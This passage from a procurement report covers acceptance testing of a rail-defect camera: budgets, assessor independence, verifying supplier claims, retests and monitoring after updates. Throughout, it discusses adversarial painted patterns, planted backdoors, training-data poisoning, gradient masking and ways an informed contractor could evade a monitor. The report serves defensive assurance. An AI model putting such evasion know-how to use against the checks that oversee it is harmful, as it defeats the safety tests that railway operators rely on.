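where *w* is the probability that the weakness exists, *d* is the probability that the test would find it, and *h* is the harm that finding it would prevent. Suppose the operator puts the chance that a dirty lens goes undetected at 30%, the chance that trials would reveal this at 90%, and the harm at €1 million. The trials are then worth €270,000 and might cost €16,000. For a backdoor, the operator might guess 1%, 30% and €3 million. The search is then worth €9,000 and costs €15,000.

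On these numbers the operator would drop the backdoor search, but if the chance of a backdoor were 5% instead of 1%, the search would be worth €45,000, and nobody can estimate the chance well enough to tell 1% from 5%. The chance also depends on the budget, because a bribed labeller is more likely to plant a backdoor after reading in the tender that nobody will look for one. The operator should therefore set a minimum budget for each weakness that could cause an accident, and use the formula only to divide the rest.

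Some tests provide little evidence at any affordable size. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far one result can shift a tester's belief under a fixed budget. For example, one camera might always report a blocked lens, while another fails to do so once in 100 trials. The faulty camera would pass 299 trials in a row only 5% of the time, so a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the good camera by 20. If the faulty camera fails only once in 10,000 trials, the same result multiplies the odds by 1.03, which hardly justifies the cost of the test. Reaching a factor of 20 would take about 30,000 trials.

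Kaur also finds that a test is worth more when the gap between good and bad systems' results is wider, regardless of how often the attacks succeed. If every bidder's camera fails against tiny changes to pixels, that test does not help the operator choose between bidders.

### Fixed and open-ended attack budgets

A fixed attack budget lets the operator compare bids. If an assessor spent 20 days attacking one camera and 40 attacking another, the second might look weaker only because of the extra 20 days. A fixed budget also makes costs and delivery dates predictable. Before an evaluation starts, ANSSI and BSI agree on the number of days it will take, based on the strength of the expected attacker and the complexity of the product. The supplier may not change the product during the evaluation. The evaluators concentrate on the features that are most critical, exposed or prone to error, and revise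 their plan based on what they find.

The right number of days is partly a matter of experience. ANSSI's *First Level Security Certification for Information Technology Products* (2011) raised the basic workload from 20 person-days to 25 at the end of a three-year trial phase. In *Does product certification really work?* (2021), Labelle and Leroy, both from ANSSI, say that this limit curbs costs, but that such a short evaluation cannot be considered exhaustive and suits only simple products. The alternative they describe, "common criteria" certification, examines a product much more fully, but it takes 6 to 18 months and soon becomes prohibitively expensive for complex products.

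A fixed budget can also benefit suppliers whose software is hard to run. If one supplier's software is so badly documented that the assessor needs 12 of the 20 days to get it running, only eight remain for attacks. The contract should start the 20 days once the assessor can run the model and compute its gradients, and charge the supplier for unreasonable delays before then.

A real attacker may be able to search for longer than the assessor. The contractor in the operator's threat model will not spend more on deceiving the camera than proper repairs would cost, but one pattern may work on many repairs. If a proper repair costs €3,000, hiding 60 bad ones would save the contractor €180,000. Twenty days of an assessor's time, at €1,500 a day, cost €30,000, so a determined contractor could afford a much longer search.

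The operator can use both kinds of budget. Each shortlisted camera gets the same five days of attacks, which is enough to rank them roughly. The assessor then attacks the winner for at least 20 days, and continues until five more days lower robust accuracy by less than one percentage point or the work reaches a stated maximum number of days. The report should include a graph of robust accuracy against days worked, because a line still falling at the end shows that the search stopped too early.

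*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a way to save money when testing attacks on language models. Testers try simple requests before elaborate ones, skip attacks on features the product does not have, and stop looking for a type of weakness after confirming one example. They report the number of exchanges with the model as a measure of cost. The first two rules suit the rail camera. Stopping after one example does not, because the operator needs to know how many of the 3,000 defects a contractor could hide, and one success shows only that the contractor could hide at least one.

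### Who should pay

In the French scheme, the manufacturer chooses the testing laboratory and pays it. This puts the cost on the company that profits from the certificate, but the laboratory then depends on a client that wants its product to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even an independent auditor may feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 of these plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2012). About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had an independent agency repeat some of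 the measurements unannounced. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, audit reports were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to show that a plant met the limits. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, and the plants also polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so better audit firms alone do not explain the drop in false reports.

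The researchers changed several things at once, so the share of the improvement due to central payment alone is unknown. Pollution audits in one Indian state also differ greatly from attacks on a camera, but the temptation is the same, and a low price is a warning sign in both cases. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that a thorough one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. Similarly, an assessor who offers 20 days of attacks for the usual price of ten probably does not intend to work all 20.

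The railway should therefore choose and pay the assessor itself, and recover the cost through the price it negotiates for the cameras. It should also pay a second assessor to repeat a randomly chosen part of the work. Where a certificate serves many buyers, the certification body could assign assessors and pay them from fees it collects from all suppliers. The railway's own project team may also want a pass to meet a deadline, so the assessor should report to someone outside that team.

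A supplier whose product fails should pay for the retest, which gives it a reason to test properly before delivery. But an assessor who earns more when a product fails has a reason to fail it, so a different assessor should do the retest. The price of a retest should also reflect how much of the product has changed. According to Labelle and Leroy, manufacturers have little incentive to correct products that already have a certificate, because a corrected product must go through most of the evaluation again.

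### An example budget

The prices and workloads in this budget are invented, except for the days and processor hours specified in the operator's clauses. The budget assumes daily rates of €500 for railway inspectors, €1,500 for assessors, €1,000 for the supplier's engineers and €8,000 for the inspection train.

| Category | Work | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Second inspector checks the labels of 6,000 photographs | 25 inspector days | €12,500 |
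| Test data | University laboratory keeps the held-back photographs | Fixed fee | €7,500 |
| Staff | Clean and simulated-fog tests | 10 assessor days | €15,000 |
| Staff | Attacks with painted patterns | 20 assessor days | €30,000 |
| Staff | Inspectors confirm that painted defects are still visible | 7 inspector days | €3,500 |
| Staff | Search for a backdoor | 10 assessor days | €15,000 |
| Staff | Three training runs with planted poison | 6 assessor days | €9,000 |
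| Computing | Attacks, backdoor search and training | 500 hours at €3 | €1,500 |
| Access | Supplier's engineers support the tests | 15 engineer days | €15,000 |
| Physical trials | Foggy mornings, blocked lens, painted scrap rail | 6 train days | €48,000 |
| Independent assessment | Test plan, check of records, report | 12 assessor days | €18,000 |
| Independent assessment | Second assessor repeats a sample | 4 assessor days | €6,000 |
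| **Tests** | | | **€181,000** |
| Retest reserve | 3,000 photographs of other known defects | 94 inspector days | €47,000 |
| Retest reserve | Repeat of the clean, fog and paint tests | 30 assessor days | €45,000 |
| **Total** | | | **€273,000** |

Doubling the price of computing would add less than 1% to the cost of the tests. The assessors' day rate matters far more. At the €4,356 that the British BSI charges, the total would rise to about €536,000. The operator should get quotes for this rate before refining any other figure.

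The reserve is based on an estimate that an inspector needs 15 minutes to find each new defect in the maintenance records and match it to a photograph. The operator should set this money aside even if the contract makes the supplier pay when its system fails the test, because the supplier may dispute the result or go out of business.

### What to cut first

Suppose the operator has to save €30,000. It should first cut the training runs with planted poison, because they test the supplier's process rather than the delivered camera. This saves €9,000 for the assessor and perhaps €6,000 for the supplier's engineers. An inspector could instead check 1,000 of the subcontractor's photographs, at two minutes each, for about €2,100. Halving the backdoor search and cutting the painted-pattern attacks from 20 days to 15 would each save another €7,500. After the cost of the inspection, these cuts save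 about €28,000, and removing one day of work each for the supplier's engineers and the assessor would cover the rest. The operator has to make these cuts before it invites bids, because they change the clauses.

Cutting the number of photographs is a false economy. Using 300 photographs of defects instead of 3,000 would save about €5,600 in label checks and almost nothing in computing. But a good camera would then often fail the fog test by chance, and each wrongful failure could trigger a retest costing many times what the operator had saved.

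If the operator stops at the first failure, the order of the tests can also save money. The expected cost is lowest when the tests run in increasing order of cost divided by probability of failure. Suppose the camera has a 30% chance of failing the fog test, which costs €15,000, and a 50% chance of failing the painted-pattern test, which costs €33,500 including the inspectors' time. The ratios are €50,000 and €67,000, so the fog test goes first. The expected cost is then €38,450, compared with €41,000 in the reverse order. However, the supplier then learns about only one fault at a time, so a camera with several faults may need several retests, and the reserve pays for only one.

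## Checking the supplier's results

Suppose the supplier provides a report showing that its camera has passed every test in the operator's clause. The operator could save much of its test budget by relying on that report, but an assessor should check it first.

Suppliers' assessments of themselves can be badly wrong. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) cites a 2022 survey of 300 American defence suppliers, whom the rules allowed to assess their own cybersecurity. Of these suppliers, 70% declared that they complied, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 language-model defences showed that robustness claims can be just as wrong. Buyers seldom hear of similar cases involving purchased products, because suppliers and customers tend to keep acceptance reports confidential.

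### The right model and the right test

The assessor should first confirm that the supplier tested the product it is delivering, by calculating the hash of the model file on the camera itself and comparing it with the hash in the test record. A mismatch isn't necessarily fraud, because suppliers often compress or convert a model to fit a smaller computer. The US Department of Defense tells its testers to consider how this affects the model.

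Even if the hashes match, other software in the camera may have changed. The assessor should therefore run the same 1,000 photographs through both the tested version and a delivered camera, and compare the scores as well as the answers. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and the delivered camera scores every photograph 0.03 lower. A photograph that scored 0.93 still counts as a defect, but one that scored 0.51 now passes as sound.

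Next, the assessor compares the supplier's test plan with the contract. Small differences can make a result useless:

| Contract | Supplier's test | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fog with visibility of 100 to 500 metres | 300 to 500 metres | Leaves out the thickest fog |
| One fixed cut-off score | A low cut-off for finding defects, a high one for false alarms | No single product achieved both results |
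| 3,000 different defects | 3,000 photographs of 400 defects | Far fewer independent trials |
| Speeds of up to 100 km/h | Footage taken at 40 km/h | Too little motion blur |

The certification company TÜV Austria has found similar mistakes in its audits. Some developers planned to sell a system across Europe but had trained and tested it only on data from German-speaking countries. Others used filters to simulate certain operating conditions and never collected real pictures of them. Some test sets were too small to support firm conclusions.

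The plan should also state which test data are synthetic and whether the model learned during the test. The Department of Defense requires both disclosures. A model that keeps learning changes during the test, so the operator would not know which version it was accepting.

### Repeating the supplier's tests

The tests on clean and foggy photographs take seconds to run, so the assessor should repeat them in full. Attacks take much longer, and repeating the supplier's own attack would only reproduce the attack's weaknesses.

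Suppose the supplier reports that the camera still found 2,500 of 3,000 defects after every attack with painted patterns. The assessor can quickly confirm the 500 failures by running the camera on the saved pictures, and a supplier has little reason to invent failures. The assessor should spend more time on the 2,500 successes and attack a random 200 of them with its own methods. If 30 of these attacks succeed, the camera would probably still find only about 2,125 of the 2,500 defects under the assessor's attacks, and no more than about 2,250 after allowing for sampling error. This is below the 2,437 the contract requires, so the supplier's pass does not stand. If none of the 200 attacks succeeds, the assessor can be 95% confident that its methods would defeat fewer than 1.5% of the 2,500, and the pass holds against those methods.

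Some tests are too expensive to repeat, such as a week of runs with the inspection train. The assessor can witness these instead, which means being present while the supplier runs them. The assessor should bring the test material on the day, read the hash from the camera and copy the raw results before anyone summarises them. Witnessing prevents a supplier from repeating a run until it gets a good result, but it does not show whether the supplier had tuned the camera to that stretch of track.

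### Tests the supplier did not choose

A supplier that knows every test can prepare for it, so the assessor needs some test cases of its own. The Department of Defense's manual lists three methods from software engineering that suit this purpose.

Differential testing gives the same inputs to several similar products and treats disagreement as a sign of error. The operator could run all the bidders' cameras on 50,000 unlabelled photographs and have inspectors look only at those on which the cameras disagree. This finds errors with little inspection work, but it misses any that all the cameras share. Fuzz testing uses random and unexpected inputs, such as half a photograph, an empty file or a picture at the wrong resolution. Combinatorial testing checks interactions between settings, for example by trying every pairing of train speed, lamp brightness and camera height.

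The operator can make surprise tests fair to the supplier by announcing the requirements and keeping only the test cases secret. If the contract requires the camera to find 90% of defects in fog, the supplier can't complain that it didn't know which defects or which mornings the assessor would choose. If the contract sets no threshold, a poor result in a surprise test can still justify further investigation, but the operator could hardly reject the camera because of it.

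### Going through the failures

A camera that barely passes the fog test misses 272 defects. An inspector who spends one minute on each can review them all in less than five hours. If 60 of the missed defects are at welds, and only 200 of the 3,000 photographs show defects at welds, the camera misses 30% of defects at welds and under 8% elsewhere. This difference is not visible in the total. TÜV Austria's auditors have met developers who concentrated on cases that confirmed their expectations, and others who found a systematic weakness but ignored it because the overall score looked good enough.

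For each failure, the inspector should record the type of defect, the conditions and whether the label is correct. If the supplier disputes 40 misses and the inspector removes those with wrong labels, the score can only rise. Some of the camera's successes probably have wrong labels too, but the supplier has no reason to dispute them. The inspector should therefore check the labels on a mixture of misses and successes without knowing which are which.

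Software that highlights which parts of a photograph most affected the score can help find a cause. TÜV Austria uses such tools to check whether a model relies on features it should not, such as a watermark. It knows of no method that can establish that a model relies on the right features.

### Reports, queries or full access

How much of this an assessor can do depends on what the supplier lets it see.

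| Question | Reports only | Queries only | Full model and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier's tests match the contract? | Yes, if the report is detailed | Yes, with the same report | Yes |
| Are the scores correct? | No | Yes, on the assessor's own photographs | Yes |
| Is the tested version the delivered one? | No | Partly, by comparing answers | Yes |
| Can painted patterns hide defects? | Only whether the supplier's attack looks weak | Black-box attacks can find some patterns | Gradient attacks can find more, but cannot rule out others |
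| Did the model learn from the test defects or from poisoned photographs? | Only the supplier's word | Hardly | Yes, as far as the records are correct |

If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier could replace it during the test. An assessor with only query access should submit the first 100 photographs again at the end and check whether the answers have changed.

The Pentagon grades its confidence in suppliers' cybersecurity in a similar way. According to Schoemaker, it has low confidence in a self-assessment, medium confidence after reviewing the supplier's security plan and interviewing the supplier, and high confidence only after checking on site that the supplier has carried out the plan. A draft rule put the annual cost to a company at about $14,300 for self-assessment and $37,000 for outside assessment and certification. The railway can likewise save money by using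 query access for the clean and fog tests. It needs the model and its data only for the painted-pattern and poisoning tests.

The US Department of Defense lists what its test organisations should help to secure in contracts. For the rail camera, the items would have these uses:

- Training and validation data let the assessor look for test defects among them and inspect the subcontractor's 40,000 photographs.
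- The model's design and parameters allow gradient attacks.
- The training settings show whether the supplier's training process could have produced the delivered model.
- Access to the developer's computers and version records may reveal tests that the supplier ran but left out of its report.
- Assurance documents on safety, software, hardware and performance in use show which risks the supplier considered.
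- Software emulations and interface documents let the assessor run the camera's software without a train.

Under the manual, programme managers should also secure the relevant data rights. This matters because a supplier may have photographs that it isn't allowed to share. The list contains no remedy if a supplier withholds something, so the railway's contract should count a requirement as failed if the assessor lacked the access needed to check it.

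### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers have good reasons to resist giving assessors full access. A competitor with the model file could copy years of work, and an attacker could use it to compute painted patterns as easily as the assessor could. Some of the training photographs may belong to other railways.

These objections have influenced American rules. The first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause let agencies test a system at any time with their own benchmarks, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The industry objected to the draft as a whole. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that under the June version, contractors need not disclose source code, model parameters or trade secrets. Without a right to the parameters, an agency allowed to run its own benchmarks could measure accuracy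 itself but would be limited to black-box attacks.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers language models that handle government data, so it could apply to a federal agency's purchase of a system for reading repair reports, but it would not apply to the camera. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that contractors show compliance on paper, through subcontract terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service. The railway should copy that provision, because a supplier's standard licence may forbid reverse engineering.

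Supervised access answers most objections about theft. The assessor works on the supplier's premises, on an offline computer, and takes away only the results and a log. However, the operator's held-back photographs would be on the supplier's computer, and the supplier's staff could watch which attacks work. Third-party custody protects both sides better. The university laboratory that keeps the photographs could also hold an encrypted copy of the model, let the assessor use both on the laboratory's computers, and keep a sealed copy in case of a dispute. The supplier would have to trust the laboratory's security, and a laboratory holding several companies' models would be an attractive target for thieves.

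Trade secrets are a strong argument against publishing a model, but a much weaker one against letting a few named people examine it under a confidentiality agreement. A supplier that built its camera on another company's hosted model may be unable to offer even this limited access, so the operator should ask bidders whether they can provide it before choosing one.

### Who is competent to assess

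Accreditation is useful but limited evidence of competence. National accreditation bodies check testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065. The operator should read the list of activities that each accreditation covers, because a laboratory accredited to measure camera sharpness may never have run an adversarial attack on a neural network.

The operator can also test candidates by giving each one three models: an ordinary one, one with a planted backdoor, and one whose defence only masks its gradients. A candidate that reports the third as robust is not ready to assess the camera.

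TÜV Austria, a specialised assessor, certifies AI systems against an audit catalogue that it presented in 2021 and has since revised. The catalogue covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy, and 13 groups of functional requirements. For adversarial inputs, the auditors ask for an analysis of possible attacks, an assessment of possible defences and tests with up-to-date attack methods. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which promotes the scheme, calls the certificate the first commercial one to cover the quality of the finished AI product as well as its development. It also reports that even advanced developers find it challenging to document this work well enough for certification, so an operator can expect gaps in honest suppliers' records too.

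In 2025 TÜV Austria still described data poisoning as future work, so a camera could be certified without anyone having checked its training data for yellow marks. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the full catalogue is not public, which prevents other auditors from using it. Buyers cannot read the exact criteria either, so they should ask for the audit report as well as the certificate.

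An assessor's independence depends partly on who pays it and partly on its other work. A company that advised the supplier on how to pass should not judge the result, because it would be assessing its own advice. The assessor should not make the final decision either. Schoemaker recounts how Frank Kendall, before becoming Secretary of the Air Force, objected to a plan under which private assessors would in effect have decided which contractors could bid for defence work. For cloud services, private auditors report to the government, which makes the decision. Schoemaker considers this arrangement feasible for AI, because an auditor would examine one product rather than all of a company's practices.

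### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The camera passes every test and its failures show no dangerous pattern | It finds 2,790 defects in fog, and the misses are spread across all types |
| Accept with restricted use | It fails only in conditions that staff can recognise and avoid | Inspectors walk the line whenever visibility is below 500 metres |
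| Require repair and a retest | The cause is clear and the supplier can plausibly fix it | It misses cracks at welds because few training photographs showed them |
| Reject | It fails badly, fails again after repair, or the supplier falsified records | It finds only 2,600 of the 3,000 defects in clean photographs |

Restricting when and where the camera is used works for bad weather but not for attacks, because a contractor can choose when and where to paint. If painted patterns can make the camera fail, inspectors have to visit every new repair.

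A restriction chosen after the test can also make the camera look better than it is. Suppose the camera finds 90% of defects on each of ten lines, and the operator tests it on 300 defects per line. If the operator excludes the three lines with the worst results, the other seven will average about 90.8% by chance. The contract should list the permitted restrictions before the test. Otherwise, the assessor should test the restricted use on new photographs.

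Remedies need the same precision. The General Services Administration's March draft let the agency suspend a system until the contractor had dealt with "performance issues", but Crowell & Moring note that the draft did not define the phrase. Under the June draft, a contractor that broke the rules on unbiased AI had to pay for removing the system only if it had received specific written notice and failed to correct the problem. A railway could use the same sequence of notice, deadline and termination, and tie it to the numerical thresholds in its clause.

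### Why a retest needs new photographs

Suppose the camera fails the fog test because it finds only 2,700 of the 3,000 defects. The supplier sees the 300 photographs with missed defects, trains the model on them and returns with a version that finds 250 of those defects as well as the original 2,700. The score is now 2,950, or 98%, but the camera may still find only 90% of the defects in new photographs with fog.

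Even if the photographs are secret, a supplier that can try as often as it likes may pass by luck. If it tries 20 versions that each have a true detection rate of 90% and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 61%. The best of them will typically find about 2,730 defects, and the clause requires 2,728.

Running several different tests in one attempt does not create this problem, because the camera must pass all of them. It instead increases the supplier's risk that a good camera will fail. A camera with a 98% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only about a 90% chance of passing them all.

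TÜV Austria suggests two ways to control the risk when several versions take a test in turn. In one, each version's test carries the full 5% risk of a wrong pass, but the series ends at the first failure. The operator's clause works this way because it allows only one attempt. In the other, the buyer divides the 5% among the versions in advance. Two attempts at 2.5% each require slightly higher scores, but a system that finds 92% of defects in fog would still pass the stricter fog test about 97% of the time.

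If the operator wants to allow a second attempt, it could replace paragraph 10 of its clause with these terms:

1. Each attempt covers one version of the product, which the assessor identifies by its hash. The supplier may not withdraw it once the test has started.
2. The system fails if it misses any threshold. The assessor shall then tell the supplier how many failures occurred and in which conditions, and may release up to 100 of the photographs concerned. These photographs shall not count in any later test.
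3. The supplier may make one repair within 90 days. The repaired version shall take every test again, on new held-back photographs.
4. In both attempts, the system shall find at least 2,733 of the 3,000 defects in fog and 2,444 with painted patterns, mark no more than 19 photographs of sound rail as "defect", and report a blocked lens in all of 368 trials.
5. The final report shall list every attempt and its results.
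6. The operator may end the contract and recover its test costs if the system fails twice, or if the supplier withholds agreed access or falsifies a record.

The whole product has to be tested again after a repair because the repair can cause new faults. For example, a model retrained to find more cracks at welds may raise more false alarms elsewhere. A supplier whose product fails again may claim that the new photographs were harder than the old ones. The operator can prevent that argument by collecting 6,000 photographs of defects before the first test and dividing them at random between the first test and the retest.

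## Testing again after changes

The operator's test results apply to one version of the camera's software, running on one type of computer, with one type of lens, on the lines it has specified. All of these may change while the camera is in service. The US Department of Defense requires its programme managers to decide in advance which criteria will trigger new tests after a system enters service, but it leaves the criteria to each programme. A railway could use these:

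| Event | Tests to repeat | Results that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Every test of the finished system, including the backdoor search | Screening of unchanged training data |
| Compression | Clean, fog, false-alarm, blocked-lens and painted-pattern tests, the backdoor search and any proof | Screening of training data, trial runs with planted poison |
| New computer | Comparison of scores on 1,000 clean and 1,000 foggy photographs, and any proof. If the scores differ, the same tests as for compression | All other results, if the scores match |
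| New camera or lens | Clean, fog, dirty-lens, false-alarm and blocked-lens tests, and painted scrap rail | Checks of the training data and the finished model for poisoning |
| New data supplier | Screening of the new data and trial runs with planted poison | All results for the installed model, until a retrained one replaces it |
| Wider operating domain | All performance tests, in the added conditions | Results for the old conditions |
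| Newly published attack | Painted-pattern test | Clean, fog, false-alarm and blocked-lens results |
| Incident | The test that should have revealed the fault, with new cases like it | Results that the cause does not affect, once the operator knows it |

After a change of camera, the operator can't retest the system with its 3,000 held-back photographs, because the old camera took them. An unchanged model would produce the same results on those photographs as before, however blurred the new camera's pictures were. Staff should photograph the same defects with both cameras and compare the model's results on each pair of pictures.

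Widening the operating domain can make a known kind of image corruption worse. For example, if the operator raises the inspection train's top speed from 100 to 160 km/h, motion blur spreads each point on the rail across about nine pixels instead of six.

Testing a new attack takes less work because the assessor needs to try it only on the photographs that the camera still handled correctly under all the earlier attacks. If there are 2,500 of these and the new attack makes the camera fail on 64, only 2,436 remain, and the contract requires 2,437.

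An update to one system can also degrade another that nobody has changed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital that uses several AI systems in sequence. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and a ward alarm adjusts its sensitivity according to those scores. An update that improves the scoring may make the alarm work less well. If the railway's maintenance software ranks repairs by the camera's scores, the operator should test that ranking after every update too.

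### How compression and new hardware affect robustness

A model commonly stores each parameter as a 32-bit number. Compressing the model to fit a small computer may replace these with 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, or 4-bit numbers, which have 16. This rounds the parameters and slightly changes every score.

The same rounding can do more harm in bad conditions, because more scores lie close to the cut-off. Suppose rounding moves scores by up to 0.03. If 30 of the 3,000 clean photographs score within 0.03 of the cut-off, compared with 240 of the foggy ones, rounding could change eight times as many answers in fog.

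*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) reports this pattern in image classifiers compressed to 4 bits. One of them, DeiT-small, lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures, but 5.6 points on pictures with very low contrast and 4.3 on pictures with heavy noise, which were among the worst cases. The accuracy of another model, ResNet-50, barely changed, but its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, while DeiT-small's shrank from 84 to 26. The method apparently left most of ResNet-50 uncompressed, so the ResNet-50 result is weak evidence that compression is safe.

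The effect can also go the other way. *CrowdCC* compared 26 crowd-counting models on four datasets, for 104 comparisons. It measured how much damaged pictures increased each model's error, as a percentage of its error on clean pictures. Compressing the models changed this percentage by a median of 0.04 points at 16 bits and 1.91 points at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the increase was smaller than before compression in 60 comparisons and larger in 44, a split that could easily be due to chance. On two of the four datasets, a different model had the lowest error on damaged pictures after compression to 8 bits. An operator should therefore compare bidders' cameras as they will be delivered.

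Compression doesn't always bring the expected savings either. On a small computer of the kind a train might carry, the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of the 104 cases. *CrowdCC* measured speed and energy use on that computer but accuracy on a data-centre processor. A supplier that did the same would leave the operator without accuracy figures for the computer on the train.

*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 15 compression methods on three networks. On a set of small pictures, 31 of the 45 compressed models handled damaged pictures at least as well as the uncompressed networks did. In the worst case, errors on damaged pictures doubled, but an ordinary test on clean pictures would have revealed a problem, because accuracy on those fell from 88% to 63%. Many of the methods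 included further training, which may explain some of the improvements.

Evidence on how compression affects resistance to deliberate attacks is mixed. Da Silva and colleagues cite one study in which models with fewer bits resisted attacks better but coped less well with natural damage, and another in which compression generally weakened resistance to attacks. The assessor should repeat the painted-pattern test on the compressed camera. Because rounding can mask gradients, the assessor should also compute patterns on the uncompressed model and try them on the compressed one.

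Some methods use sample pictures, called calibration data, to decide how many bits each part of a model needs. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) damaged only these pictures and compared the choices before and after. The rank correlation was as low as 0.06 for CLADO, an existing method, and at least 0.96 for the paper's own method. The supplier should therefore record and hash its calibration pictures, as it does its training data.

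### What the draft ISO/IEC standard asks for

ISO/IEC's draft standard on robustness testing, DIS 24029-3, recommends that suppliers run a statistical check when deployment changes a network's arithmetic or software, to show that the network still meets its earlier thresholds. This is only a recommendation, so the railway's contract needs to make the check compulsory.

For a system in operation, the draft requires someone to collect representative data regularly and test the system against the original thresholds. It sets no interval but calls for more frequent tests where the risk is higher. A model that continues to learn must be tested on both old and new data, which would show, for example, whether learning from snowy photographs had made the camera worse in summer. A re-evaluation must repeat the original tests and document how the network and its operating domain have changed.

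### Allowing updates without a full reassessment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker submits a plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the changes' benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission. An update that misses the criteria falls outside the plan and will probably need a new submission.

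FDA recommends that the plan include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Retraining on new data of the same type or adding support for another make of scanner may qualify, but a new intended use does not. FDA also recommends that the plan state whether updates install automatically and whether every device gets the same update. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps the plan's three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

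The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach but leaves more to the provider. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Schnurr explains is a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, tests do not have to be repeated on aspects that a modification does not affect. This exemption is hard to use for a retrained model, because training may have changed every parameter.

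Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. For most high-risk uses they also carry out that assessment themselves, so a provider could in effect approve its own later changes in advance. FDA's system is stricter because a regulator has to approve the plan. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to distinguish routine updates from substantial modifications. A buyer that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr leaves open whether changing a cut-off score through the supplier's own settings could count as a substantial modification.

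The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. For general-purpose models, the Commission generally presumes a significant change only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That rule helps decide whether a modified model is legally new, and a railway shouldn't use it to decide what to test. When Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues added a correction that increased the compressed ResNet-50's file size by less than 1%, its accuracy under one type of heavy noise rose from 19.7% to 27.0%. A bad update of the same size might lower accuracy by as much.

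Aviation offers less guidance on routine updates. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration separates "learned" systems, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" systems, which adapt in use and need extra monitoring. EASA's approach also continues into operation, but the paper finds that practical guidance for this phase is vague and depends largely on developers and operators.

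The FDA's approach suits the railway best. The contract could allow the supplier to retrain the model once a year on photographs from the same lines and type of camera, provided the new version meets every original threshold on new held-back photographs. Any other change would need the operator's written consent. The assessor should also compare each update with the version the operator first accepted. If the comparison is only with the previous version, a camera that started well above the threshold could lose half a point every year without anyone objecting.

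### Monitoring and false alarms

Between tests, software can monitor the photographs and the camera's labels for changes, such as in average brightness, sharpness, or the shares of photographs marked "defect" and "unusable". A sudden change can reveal a loose lens or a new kind of ballast, but it doesn't show whether the labels are correct. If the share marked "defect" halves, the track may have improved or the camera may be missing more cracks.

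Even a good monitor produces many false alarms. Suppose it checks 20 statistics a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the statistics are independent, at least one alarm will sound on 18% of days, or about 66 days a year. Requiring the same statistic to be abnormal two days running would reduce this to less than one false alarm a year, but would delay real alarms by a day. This rule doesn't prevent false alarms caused by foggy weather, which can last all week, so the operator should also compare each day with others that had similar weather.

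Searching for individual suspicious photographs is harder. Suppose the train takes 100,000 photographs a day, ten of which show paint meant to deceive the camera. A monitor that flags 90% of the painted photographs and 1% of the others produces nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At one minute each, checking them would take an inspector 17 hours. A stricter setting might flag only 30% of the painted photographs and 0.01% of the others, which gives about three real alarms and ten false ones. The monitor would still have a 97% chance of catching at least one of the ten if its misses were independent. They might not be, because a contractor who knew how the monitor worked could design one pattern that it always missed.

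To find out whether the camera still works, the operator needs labelled photographs from service. Inspectors on foot could record 300 defects a month in clear weather without seeing the camera's answers. The operator would raise an alarm if the camera found fewer than 276 of them. The chance of this is about 1% if the camera still finds 95% of defects, and about 86% if its true rate has fallen to 90%. This limit is lower than an acceptance test would allow, because its purpose is to detect deterioration without a false alarm every few months. After a year the operator would also have 3,600 new photographs of defects, which the university laboratory could keep for testing the next update.

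### Models on the supplier's servers

The operator can check the hash of a file on its own train, but not of a model on someone else's servers. The language model that reads repair reports might run on such servers, and the supplier could replace it overnight. Schnurr describes a vendor that significantly alters a recruitment system's accuracy by changing the general-purpose model inside it. Providers also test new versions by sending them requests from randomly selected users.

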